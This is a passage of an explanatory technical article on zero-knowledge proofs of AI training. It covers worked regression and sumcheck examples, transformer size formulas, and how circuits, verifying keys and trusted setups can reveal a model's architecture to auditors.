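# What zero-knowledge proofs of AI training reveal through proof size, circuit shape and public parameters

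## What does a zero-knowledge proof of training prove, and what does it hide?

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that lets the developer of a machine-learning model convince an outsider of a claim about the model's training or performance without handing over the model or the data. The trainer makes the proof and the auditor checks it (cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier). The auditor could be a regulator, a customer or the other side in a lawsuit. Regulators have a reason to want such proofs. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and enforcement relies on what developers report about themselves (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026).

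*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) observed that an ordinary proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem. For example, the obvious way to prove that a road network has a round trip passing through every town exactly once is to show the trip, which also gives the trip away. The paper defined zero-knowledge proofs as those that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the proposition. In a proof of training, the secret corresponding to the trip consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data, and every value computed along the way.

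### One training step, taken apart

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two features and its weights are currently w = (1, 2). The trainer takes a batch of two records: features (1, 2) with true answer 4, and features (3, 1) with true answer 6. One step of gradient descent, the standard way to improve weights, is

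w′ = w − (a/B) · Xᵀ(Xw − y)

where X holds the records as rows, y holds the true answers, B is the batch size and a is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), use the same update for logistic regression, with one extra function that squashes each prediction into the range from 0 to 1. With a = 1 and B = 2, the predictions Xw are (5, 5), the errors are (1, −1), the gradient sum Xᵀ(Xw − y) is (−2, 1), and the new weights are (2, 1.5).

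To prove this step, the trainer first writes it as a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications over a finite field (whole numbers that wrap around at some large prime p). This circuit has ten multiplications and eight additions or subtractions. With K features and B records, it has 2BK + K multiplications. Larger models also need table lookups for functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic. To represent fractions, the trainer multiplies each number by 2ᵐ and rounds it, then stores any negative result as p minus its absolute value. With m = 1, the weight 1.5 becomes 3. The product of two stored numbers contains the factor 2ᵐ twice, so the circuit needs a rounding step to remove one of them.

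The witness is the set of secret values that fill the circuit. The trainer publishes commitments to some of them. A commitment is a short fingerprint of a piece of data mixed with a random string, so that the trainer cannot later swap the data and the auditor cannot recover it from the fingerprint. Without the random string, an auditor could compute the fingerprints of guesses until one matched, which is feasible for a small dataset. The statement is the public claim that the trainer knows weights and data matching these fingerprints, and that this circuit turns the old weights into the new ones. It includes everything the auditor must know to check the claim. The proof is the message, or exchange of messages, that convinces the auditor the statement is true.

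| Line of the step | Value in the example | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | one gradient step of linear regression | the rule itself |
| Features per record, K | 2 | the number |
| Batch size, B | 2 | the number |
| Learning rate, a | 1 | the number |
| Number format | m = 1, prime p | both |
| Old weights, w | (1, 2) | a fingerprint |
| Records X and answers y | (1, 2), (3, 1) and 4, 6 | a fingerprint |
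| Predictions, Xw | (5, 5) | nothing, or a fingerprint |
| Errors, Xw − y | (1, −1) | nothing, or a fingerprint |
| Gradient sum | (−2, 1) | nothing, or a fingerprint |
| New weights, w′ | (2, 1.5) | a fingerprint |

Whoever designs the proof chooses what is public and what stays hidden. Garg and colleagues, for instance, make the starting weights public. But most existing systems make the items in the top rows of the table public, and for a commercial model those amount to its design and training recipe.

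### The simulator, and where the guarantee stops

A zero-knowledge proof system has three defining properties. Under completeness, an honest trainer with a true statement succeeds. Under soundness, a cheating trainer with a false statement fails, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge is the harder one to define, because it has to capture "the auditor learns nothing", and cryptographers do that with an imaginary algorithm called a simulator. For every efficient strategy V* that an auditor might follow, there must exist an efficient simulator S such that, for every true statement x with witness w,

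S(x) ≈ the full record of V*'s conversation with the real trainer, who holds x and w.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. The simulator never receives w, so the auditor could have produced an indistinguishable transcript without the trainer. As Goldreich explains in his tutorial *Zero-Knowledge*, whatever someone can feasibly compute from the proof, they can also feasibly compute from the valid assertion alone.

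A simulator can produce convincing transcripts without a witness, but this doesn't break soundness, because the simulator has a freedom that no real trainer has. MPC-in-the-head, a technique that Garg and colleagues build on, illustrates the difference. The trainer splits the witness into shares for a set of imaginary parties, runs their joint computation privately, and commits to what each party saw. The auditor then picks a few parties at random, and the trainer opens their records so the auditor can check that they are consistent. Those few shares carry no information about the witness. The simulator picks the parties first, invents consistent records for them, and fills the other records with junk, which the commitments hide. A cheating trainer can't do this, because the auditor picks the parties only after receiving the commitments.

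The simulator receives the entire statement x, so the zero-knowledge guarantee does not cover anything in x or anything an auditor can compute from it. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal even when the proof system fully satisfies the definition.

In the regression example, suppose the trainer publishes both the old weights (1, 2) and the new weights (2, 1.5), and hides only the data. The auditor can subtract the new weights from the old and multiply by B/a to get the gradient sum (−2, 1), which is a direct function of the private records. The auditor could do this without any proof, so the leak is not a flaw in the proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) includes this limit in its definition, which says the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data "beyond what the claim itself reveals".

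The circuit is usually public too. In the standard formulation that Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, a key-generation algorithm takes the circuit as input and produces a proving key and a verifying key, both public parameters. Zero knowledge then protects the witness of that known circuit. As a result, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the training process.

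The definition of zero knowledge requires the simulator to match the real proof in length as well as content, so the length can depend only on public quantities. This is why designers put sizes in the statement. A plain zero-knowledge guarantee covers the messages the auditor sees, but not the time the trainer took to produce them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the blockchain world often call proofs "ZK" when they are merely succinct, meaning short and quick to check. A succinct proof without the zero-knowledge property is not guaranteed to hide even the witness.

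### The formal notion of a proof of training

Garg and colleagues gave the notion its formal definition in 2023. They start from a public learning algorithm C that takes data and randomness and outputs a model: model = C(data, rand). A proof of training for C consists of three procedures:

- Commit(data, rand) outputs a commitment σ.
- Prove(data, rand) outputs the model, a commitment σ′ to the model, and a proof π.
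- Verify(σ, σ′, π) outputs accept or reject.

An honest run must always pass. No efficient cheater may get the auditor to accept a model other than the one C produces from the committed data and randomness. And a simulator must be able to imitate the triple (σ, σ′, π) when given only the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme is to break. This is in substance the same as the general definition, even though the simulator doesn't receive a statement, because both sides know the fixed algorithm C in advance and the simulator makes up the commitments itself. The authors say that, besides the proof and commitments, the auditor holds the specification of the training algorithm, "such as the number of steps, architecture, learning rate, batch size".

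For efficiency, they also required the proof's length to grow more slowly than the training's running time T, and the trainer's work to grow no faster than T log T. Their own system handled logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Training took about one second in ordinary arithmetic. Proving took 3,690 seconds for checks on the data and 518 seconds for the training itself, about 4,200 times as long in total, excluding a preparatory phase that they did not time.

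A zero-knowledge proof of training only connects one fingerprint to another. Garg and colleagues assume that the trainer committed honestly to the data, and an auditor who wants to know whether the dataset contains, say, pirated books needs a further proof about the same fingerprint. A trainer who is free to choose the randomness might also pick a convenient seed, so Garg and colleagues suggest that the auditor could generate it instead.

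### Trajectory, checkpoint and sampled steps

Later work has loosened the term, and systems that go by the name of proof of training now support three rather different claims.

A trajectory claim covers the whole path from the starting weights to the final ones, as the 2023 definition requires. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how this can work for a language model. The trainer commits to the data and the initial state, then proves for each step that the batch came from the committed data, that the loss and gradients follow the declared procedure, and that the optimizer updated correctly. Each step's proof ties a hash of the state before to a hash of the state after. Recursion, which means proving that one has correctly checked earlier proofs, combines the step proofs into one certificate per pass over the data and finally into a single short proof. Of the three claims,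 only this one fully accounts for where a model came from, so a developer would need it to answer an accusation of theft. The proving work grows with every step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the time to prove one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model, at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

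A checkpoint claim covers only the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed weights' loss on them. The work required doesn't depend on the length of training, because the proof doesn't cover training. For the same reason, a stolen copy of the weights would pass as easily as an honestly trained model.

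Checkpoint claims must also concern something a computer can calculate. If the property depends on an outside source, such as a physician or a laboratory, Chiesa and colleagues prove that zero-knowledge verification is impossible in general, even if the auditor spends more time than the original computation took. They make it possible by having the source sign its answers.

A sampled-step claim falls between the two. The trainer commits to every step, and the auditor then picks some steps at random for the trainer to prove. Two early systems for outsourced training, VeriML and zkMLaaS, proved randomly chosen iterations this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose it for the largest training runs, but nobody has built their design yet. In their scheme, the auditor picks a step, a block of numbers within that step, and 4,605 random entries of the block. If at least 1 per cent of the entries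 are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 picks miss the wrong ones is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

Random opening works less well across steps, because it can easily miss a single false one. Suppose a run has a million steps and the auditor opens 1,000. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, the trainer goes undetected with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000. If only one step is false, the trainer goes undetected 99.9 per cent of the time, and one false step is enough to substitute weights from an undeclared run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add other safeguards, including devices that record traffic between machines.

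The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the same dependence. It fingerprints the weights at every update and replays updates with a set probability, and its bound on undetected cheating depends on the number of invalid updates. The system adds little overhead, slowing a run with 2 billion weights by at most 19 per cent. However, the practical version relies on an obfuscated program that the trainer supposedly cannot forge, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics.

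### How a transformer's shape fixes its size

The models at issue are mostly transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of d numbers, where d is the width, and passes it through L layers of the same form. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately by expanding its d numbers to a larger feed-forward width f and then shrinking them back to d. Attention is split into h parallel heads, each handling d/h of the numbers. Liang and colleagues treat OPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder as instances of this design that differ in normalization, position encoding, attention layout and feed-forward function.

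In the plain version, attention has four d × d matrices and the feed-forward part has one d × f matrix and one f × d matrix. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of parameters (another word for weights) is

P ≈ L · (4d² + 2df) + Vd

With the common choice f = 4d, the layers have 12Ld² parameters in total. The number of heads doesn't affect this count, because adding heads only cuts the same matrices into thinner slices. It does matter in models where heads share some of their matrices. If h heads share g sets of keys and values, 4d² becomes 2d²(1 + g/h). Many recent models also have a third feed-forward matrix, which changes 2df to 3df.

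Meta's published configuration of Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula. It has L = 126, d = 16,384, f = 53,248, h = 128, g = 8, V = 128,256, and separate vocabulary tables for input and output. The formula gives 401.6 billion parameters in the layers and 4.2 billion in the tables, for a total of 405.8 billion.

The cost of training follows from a similarly simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × P × N

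where N is the number of tokens processed. On the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about twice as much, because it needs gradients for the weights and for the intermediate values. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite from Meta's report.

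The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which add roughly 12Ldn operations per token for sequences of n tokens, or about 8 per cent for this model at n = 8,192. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights on any token, so P must count only the active ones. Kimi K2 has roughly a trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active, so using the total would overstate its training operations about thirtyfold.

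Garg and colleagues' auditor receives a statement that contains the inputs to these formulas. The architecture gives P, and the number of steps times the batch size times the sequence length gives N. The auditor can therefore calculate the size of the model and the compute used to train it before opening the proof.

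## What does the circuit reveal about the model's architecture?

A proof convinces the auditor only that some secret values satisfy a particular circuit, so the auditor needs to know what that circuit is. Suppose a trainer claims that a model reaches a loss of 2.1 on a test set and sends a proof with a verifying key, a short description of the circuit that the auditor uses to check the proof. The trainer could have built a circuit that reads the committed weights, ignores them and outputs 2.1. The proof would be valid but would show nothing about the model's loss. To rule this out, the auditor normally receives the circuit itself, or compiles it from the declared architecture, and derives the verifying key from it.

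Liang and colleagues take two more precautions in their checkpoint proofs. The trainer must fix the circuit before the auditor picks the test sequences, and so cannot tailor the circuit to them. The auditor also rebuilds every lookup table, because a trainer who supplied the table for the activation function (the nonlinear function inside each feed-forward part) could substitute a different function. The auditor must know the architecture to rebuild the tables, and the proof then certifies what the trainer declared.

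### How sumcheck works

Liang and colleagues build their proof on sumcheck, a protocol that checks a sum over 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. For example, suppose the trainer claims that the inner product of two secret lists, x = (1, 2, 3, 1) and w = (2, 0, 1, 3), is 8. Each position in a list of four has a two-bit address, so the check takes two rounds.

In round one, the trainer replaces the first address bit with a variable X, drawing a straight line through the two values that the bit selects between. The list x becomes (1 + 2X, 2 − X) and w becomes (2 − X, 3X). The trainer sends the sum of the products, 2 + 9X − 5X². The auditor checks that this polynomial's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 8 (2 + 6) and replies with a random number, say 3. The trainer must now show that the polynomial's value at 3, which is −16, equals the inner product of the shortened lists (7, −1) and (−1, 9).

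Round two repeats this with the second bit. The trainer sends (7 − 8X)(−1 + 10X). The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, −7 and −9, add up to −16, and replies with a random number, say 2. The trainer must now show that x takes the value −9 and w takes the value 19 at the point (3, 2), which it does by opening the commitments there. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at two points at most, and in a real proof the auditor draws from a field of about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so a cheating trainer has almost no chance of passing.

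A matrix product reduces to the same exercise. Let Y = XW, where X has B rows and I columns and W has I rows and O columns. The auditor draws random points u_B and u_O and asks about a single value:

Y(u_B, u_O) = Σ_b X(u_B, b) · W(b, u_O)

The right-hand side is an inner product of length I, so proving it takes log₂ I rounds, however large B and O are. The two random points have log₂ B and log₂ O coordinates. These logarithms have to be whole numbers, so the trainer pads each dimension with zeros up to a power of two.

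Liang and colleagues make the protocol zero-knowledge by adding a random mask to every polynomial the trainer sends. The mask hides the coefficients, which would otherwise reveal facts about x and w, but it does not hide the number of rounds.

### Reading a two-layer transformer

This example uses a toy transformer with two layers, width 16, two attention heads, feed-forward width 64, a vocabulary of 256 tokens, and an input of eight tokens. The proof runs from the output back to the input.

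The loss formula turns the trainer's claimed loss into a claim about the output scores at one random point. Those scores are the last layer's output times an output matrix, so a sumcheck over the 16 columns reduces this claim to two others, one about the output matrix and one about the last layer's output. The auditor sets aside the claim about the matrix and checks it against the committed weights at the end. The next step starts from the claim about the layer's output and works back through the feed-forward part, then attention, to a claim about the output of the layer below. Between steps, the auditor checks that the claim produced by one step is exactly the claim that the next step proves. After the lowest layer, only the test sequences remain, which are public.

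A skip connection, which adds the input of one part of the model to that part's output, needs no sumcheck. The claim about the sum splits into two claims, one about the part's output and one about its input. Both later become claims about the same table.

| Stage of the proof | What passes between trainer and auditor | What the auditor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | 4 rounds, then a weight claim with 4 + 8 coordinates | width up to 16, vocabulary up to 256 |
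| Skip connection | one claim splits in two, with no rounds | the part's input joins its output |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 6 rounds | feed-forward width up to 64 |
| Activation | lookups in a table of pairs (x, max(0, x)) | the activation is ReLU |
| Normalization | lookups in an inverse-square-root table, plus a term for the mean | LayerNorm, since its rival RMSNorm has no mean |
| Attention | two 3-round sumchecks for each head | two heads of width up to 8, up to 8 tokens |
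| All stages between the output matrix and the input | the pattern occurs twice | two layers |

Putting these numbers into the parameter formula for transformers gives about 10,240 weights. The circuit also reveals the number of heads, which that formula leaves out, in two ways. The count of sumchecks reflects it, and the auditor needs the width of each head to rebuild the softmax tables, which turn attention scores into proportions.

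Real models differ visibly in the same way. Liang and colleagues count 1,926 arguments, meaning sumchecks and lookups, in a proof for OPT-1.3B and 1,180 for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. According to their published configurations, both models have 24 layers and a width of 2,048, but OPT has 32 heads and DeepSeek-Coder has 16. If each extra head required two more matrix products per layer, OPT's proof would have 24 × 16 × 2 = 768 more arguments, close to the actual gap of 746. Someone who saw only the list of messages could probably tell the two models apart.

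Because of padding, the messages alone don't fully determine the model's dimensions. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pads the feed-forward matrix of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from 3,072 by 768 to 4,096 by 1,024. Any width from 513 to 1,024 would give the same number of rounds. Since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, that range covers almost a fourfold difference in model size. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, however, the auditor knows the exact architecture because it is a public input.

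### Compiled circuits

Other systems translate the whole model into one large grid of cells instead of proving it layer by layer. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns a model written in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, into this kind of circuit for the proof system halo2. Each cell holds a field element, and the number of rows must be a power of two. Gates are polynomial equations that the cells of a row must satisfy, and selector columns mark which gate applies to which row. Copy constraints require two cells anywhere in the grid to be equal. Lookup constraints require a group of cells in a row to appear in a fixed table.

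An auditor with the grid's layout can reconstruct the model's architecture. A long run of dot-product gates is a matrix multiplication, and its length gives the matrix's dimensions. Copy constraints connect the gates, so a skip connection appears as a layer's input copied into a later addition. A ReLU table reveals the activation function, and its size reveals the precision, because a table for b-bit numbers has at least 2ᵇ rows. The compiler unrolls loops and doesn't support branching, so the input length is also fixed in the circuit.

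The size of the grid alone is a much weaker clue. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding a single 16-bit ReLU to a grid with 10 columns and 2²⁰ rows, 100 of which are still free. The most efficient solution is to build the ReLU from the existing arithmetic gates, which takes 32 rows and no table. For 2¹⁸ ReLUs, a table may be better. The compiler picks the layout by estimating proving time for the whole model on the trainer's hardware, so one model can have several layouts. An auditor who knew only the grid's dimensions could still compile likely candidates and compare their dimensions. ZKML's auditors don't need to do this, because their software takes the full model circuit as an input.

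Circuit dimensions can reveal more in one part of a system than in another. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives every layer its own halo2 proofs and links the layers with a chain of hashes, so anyone can count the layers by counting the links. For engineering reasons, Wang fixed the feed-forward circuit at 2¹⁷ rows for every width from 64 to 768, leaving some rows empty in smaller models, so its row count doesn't reveal the width. The attention circuit grows from 2¹⁴ rows at width 16 to 2²² at width 256, so an auditor can get the width from its row count.

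### What a training circuit adds

A circuit for inference (a single run of a finished model) describes only the forward pass. A circuit for training also describes the backward pass and the weight update, which include much of the training recipe.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which proves training by stochastic gradient descent one batch at a time. The circuit contains a forward pass for every layer, but a backward pass and an update only for layers that are not frozen, so an auditor can see which layers of a pre-trained model the trainer fine-tuned. The forward and backward passes run on every example in the batch, so the batch size is one of the circuit's dimensions.

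The values the circuit carries from one training step to the next reveal the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new weights. Plain gradient descent carries over only the weights, which fill one table the size of the model. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also carries two running averages for every weight, so its circuit has three such tables.

Precision matters more in training than in inference because training multiplies small gradients by a small learning rate, and coarse rounding turns the results into zero. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding down, as earlier inference proofs did, lowered image classifiers' accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points compared with rounding to the nearest value. They also needed a scale factor of 2¹⁵ to bring three image classifiers within 0.7 points of ordinary training. Higher precision requires larger lookup tables,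 and the proving time for a single image rose from 47.5 seconds at a scale of 2¹² to 328 seconds at 2¹⁵. A trainer therefore has a strong reason to use no more precision than the model needs, and an auditor can learn from the table sizes how much precision that was.

The circuit may also give clues about the loss function. In Liang and colleagues' design, changing the loss replaces only the component at the end of the forward pass. They note that preference tuning, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, keeps the same transformer but may run it twice for each loss value. A training circuit with two forward passes per step would be a fair hint of preference tuning.

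### Shapes and values

Whether a fact can stay secret depends largely on how the circuit uses it. The number of layers, width, batch size, sequence length and number of bits set the circuit's shape. Changing any of them changes the number of gates or rounds, so a standard proof cannot hide them in the witness. The weights, data, gradients and random seed are only values that pass through the gates, so the witness can hold them without affecting the auditor's check.

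The learning rate is usually public, but in principle a circuit can multiply the gradient by a committed secret rate as easily as by a known one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a scheme that comes close to this. Changing a hyperparameter (a setting such as the learning rate) makes the proof fail, while the auditor receives only digests, budgets and confirmation that the run followed the agreed policy. In the earlier regression example, the auditor saw both the old and the new weights, so a secret learning rate would have hidden the length of the private gradient but not its direction.

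A secret learning rate weakens the claim. If the trainer could choose a new rate at every step, they could set it to zero for some steps, which would leave the weights unchanged, and the declared number of steps would mean little. The auditor should at least require one committed schedule for the whole run and a proof that its values lie within a sensible range.

Activation functions are easier to hide than shapes but harder to hide than values. A trainer could commit to a function's lookup table instead of publishing it, but the auditor would then need another proof that the table holds a legitimate function.

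A trainer can also make a model look bigger than it is by adding dummy parts, but must then prove those parts too. For example, a layer whose output matrix is all zeros adds nothing to its skip connection, and the zeros are hidden in the witness. An inference proof for a 24-layer circuit therefore guarantees only that the model has at most 24 working layers. Likewise, the circuit's width is only an upper bound on the model's working width.

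### What the systems declare public

Researchers often say that a proof hides "the model" when they mean the weights. For example, *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) proves predictions of convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters called kernels across an image, "without leaking any information about the model itself". *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists what existing proofs for such networks reveal: the number and order of layers, the kernel sizes, the strides (how far a kernel moves at a time) and the skip connections, which together make up the entire architecture.

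| System | What it proves | What the auditor knows | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkCNN* | a prediction, or accuracy on a public dataset | all layers and their connections | weights |
| zkDL, by Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL* | training steps | network structure, number of steps, optimizer, learning rate | weights, data |
| ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | training steps, then an audit of data or weights | architecture, the update procedure, the audit's result | weights, data |
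| ZKML, by Chen and colleagues | an inference | the model circuit | weights |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | a checkpoint's loss | architecture, loss function, test sequences, number formats, lookup tables | weights, activations |

*zkCNN* reveals the architecture because its protocol adapts sumcheck to convolutions, and an auditor has to know which operation comes next to follow the reductions. This disclosure isn't necessary, since Guo and colleagues have since built a proof for convolutional networks that keeps the architecture secret. Most designers seem to have given speed a higher priority. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cuts the proving time for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, to 12.6 seconds, 6.7 times faster than *zkCNN*, but still aims to protect only the weights.

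zkDL is more interesting, because its proof no longer follows the order of the network. ReLU is not an arithmetic operation, so it breaks the chain of equations between one layer and the next. Sun and colleagues repair each break by committing to extra values: the bits of every number that enters a ReLU, and of the corresponding gradient on the way back. Once the trainer has committed to the values on both sides of each break, the layers no longer depend on each other within the proof. Sun and colleagues call the resulting design FAC4DNN, a flat arithmetic circuit for deep neural networks. The trainer stacks all tables of the same shape, across layers and training steps, and proves the whole stack with one sumcheck. For N matrix products this adds only about log₂ N rounds, where separate proofs would multiply the length by N.

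Stacking also removes information. A stack from 8 layers and 1,000 steps holds 8,000 products and adds 13 rounds, as does a stack from 4 layers and 2,000 steps. The auditor can therefore no longer distinguish depth from length of training by the number of rounds alone. Tables of different shapes need separate stacks, however, so the auditor can still see how many distinct shapes the network has.

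In practice the trainer gains nothing from this, because Sun and colleagues assume that both sides agree beforehand on the network structure, the number of steps, the optimizer and the learning rate. Agreeing on the learning rate looks like a convenience, for the reasons above, but agreeing on the structure is harder to drop. The auditor still has to check that the output of one layer is the input of the next, and with everything in one stack, that means knowing which slice connects to which. *zkGPT* similarly puts many network layers into the same circuit layers, but it does so to keep more processor cores busy, and the function being proved remains public.

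Waiwitlikhit and colleagues are the most open about this disclosure. They write in their abstract that ZkAudit keeps the weights secret "but not architecture", and they list this as one of its two major limitations, leaving it to future research. The disclosure seems especially incidental to the audits they describe. A rights holder who wants to know whether a dataset contains her photographs only needs to know that the trainer produced this model from this dataset, not how many layers the model has. The architecture is revealed because the proof of training needs a fixed circuit, and because without one the trainer could "train" with a procedure that ignores the data.

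Chen and colleagues also state that ZKML requires the architecture to be public. They don't consider this a significant constraint for many applications, given the trend towards open models such as variants of Llama. That judgement about the 2024 market is reasonable for a company that builds on an open model, but it doesn't help a developer whose architecture is a trade secret.

### Mixture-of-experts models

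All of this assumes that the model performs the same operations on every input. Mixture-of-experts models don't, because a small gating network picks a few of a layer's many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, for each token. The computation therefore depends on the data, while a circuit is fixed in advance.

The simplest way to hide which experts the model chooses is to put every expert into the circuit, run all of them on every token, and multiply the unwanted results by zero. But this loses all the computation saved by running only a few experts per token. For Kimi K2, which uses a small share of its weights for each token, it would multiply the proving work by roughly thirty.

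In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) reduces the proving work for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, by proving only the chosen experts' computations. The trainer also proves that the gating network computed its scores correctly and that the chosen experts have the top scores. To prove the selection, the trainer sorts the scores and shows that the sorted list is a reordering of the original. For the lists (5, 2, 9) and (2, 5, 9), this means evaluating (z − 5)(z − 2)(z − 9) and (z − 2)(z − 5)(z − 9) at a random z. At z = 10 both equal 40, and lists that were not reorderings of each other would almost certainly give different results. Comparing neighbours then shows that the sorted list is in order, and the selected scores are the ones at its end. Wang cuts large operations into segments of fixed size, proves each one, and merges the proofs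 recursively into a single proof. He benchmarked other parts of the model, such as embedding and softmax, but not the expert layers.

If each expert has its own published fingerprint and the proof refers to it, the auditor sees which expert handled which token. These choices can stay in the witness, hidden from the auditor, if the merged proof instead checks internally that each fingerprint belongs to the committed model.

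The number of tokens each expert handles can still leak information. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, so on a sequence of 4,096 tokens an expert handles 128 on average, but a popular one may get several hundred and another none. If each expert's circuit matches its actual load, the circuit sizes depend on the secret data. This breaks the condition for zero knowledge that a proof's length can depend only on public quantities. The leak matters because routing carries information about the text. *CryptoMoE* (2025) addresses the same problem in private inference, where cryptography hides a user's input from the company that runs the model. It balances the loads across experts and selects tokens by confidence to protect accuracy.

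A proof of training could copy this by giving every expert a fixed capacity. A capacity of 128 tokens would add no dummy work in the example above, but it would force the trainer to turn tokens away from popular experts. A capacity of 256, the next power of two, would turn away fewer tokens but double the work in the expert layers. The trainer would also have to apply the same limit during training, since the proof covers the actual computation. The auditor would still know the number of experts, their size and how many each token uses, which is enough to work out the total and active number of weights.

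## What do the public parameters and the size of the proof reveal?

An auditor who has the circuit can read the architecture directly from it. Others, such as a rival, may see only a published proof without its statement, or only the setup data, the verifying key and the fingerprints of the weights. The sizes of some of these objects depend on the model.

### Setups

Most short proofs use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can compute a point [x] from a number x, but nobody can feasibly recover x from [x]. Adding two points adds the numbers behind them, so [x] + [y] = [x + y]. Many proof systems begin with a trusted setup, in which someone picks a secret number τ, publishes points computed from it, and destroys τ. Anyone who kept τ could forge proofs, so several parties usually run the setup together, and the setup is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

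Groth16, which the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, needs a new setup for every circuit because the published points encode that circuit's equations. A Groth16 proof always consists of three points, 192 bytes on the widely used curve BLS12-381, so its length reveals nothing. The verifying key contains five points, plus one for each public input (each number in the statement), and takes up 384 + 48ℓ bytes for ℓ public inputs. An 864-byte key therefore reveals that the statement contains ten numbers.

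The setup reveals more than the key does. A trainer who ran it alone would know τ, so other people have to take part. Someone the auditor trusts also has to check that the keys match the circuit, and that person sees the whole architecture. Every new architecture needs a new setup, so an outsider who can watch the setups can count the architectures.

Plonk and Marlin, both from 2019, use one universal setup for all circuits up to a maximum size. The setup's participants publish [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on up to [τᴺ], so an observer learns N. This reveals little if the trainer uses an existing public setup with plenty of room. Commissioning an unusually large setup hints at the largest single circuit the trainer plans to prove, but that may still reveal little about the model. Wang's ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, cuts each operation into segments of 16 to 224 numbers and merges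 the proofs, so the setup only has to fit a segment.

Other systems need no trusted setup. Anyone can derive their public points by hashing a fixed phrase, so the points carry no information about the model. However, avoiding the trusted setup tends to make the proof's length, or the work of checking it, depend on the circuit. In the comparison by Wu, Homsi and Zhang in *Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud*, Groth16, Plonk and Marlin have proofs of constant size that take constant time to check. Of the two schemes without a trusted setup, one has proofs that grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size and a checking time proportional to that size. The other's proof size and checking time both grow with the square of the logarithm.

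| Setup | Examples | What the setup data reveal | Length of a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per circuit | Groth16 | the circuit, to whoever checks the setup | constant |
| universal | Plonk, Marlin | a maximum circuit size | constant |
| no trusted setup | Hyrax, halo2 with inner-product commitments | nothing about the model | grows with the circuit |

### Verifying keys

A universal setup isn't specific to any circuit, so the trainer or auditor has to derive a verifying key for each one. In the original version of Plonk, this key has eight commitments. Five record which gate is in which row, and three record how the gates connect. The auditor also needs the number of rows and public inputs. The number of rows is a power of two because Plonk uses a fast transform that works best at those sizes. A circuit with 1.1 million gates and one with 2 million both get 2²¹ rows, so an observer learns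 the size of the circuit to within a factor of two.

The key always has the same length, but its contents are a fingerprint of the circuit, normally computed without any added randomness. Anyone can therefore test a guess at the architecture by compiling it, computing its key and comparing it with the real one. A match confirms the whole architecture, including details that sizes alone would not show, such as the order of the layers. The guess has to reproduce the compiler's layout exactly, which makes the search harder, but it can still succeed because compilers are often open source.

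The number of different keys can also reveal whether a model's layers share one design. Wang's NanoZK proves a transformer layer by layer and can reuse one setup for every circuit of the same shape, so a model with 12 identical layers needs only one set of keys. If the early layers had ordinary feed-forward parts and the later ones had mixture-of-experts parts, the trainer would need two sets, and an observer could tell that the model mixes two designs.

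### Public inputs, tables and number formats

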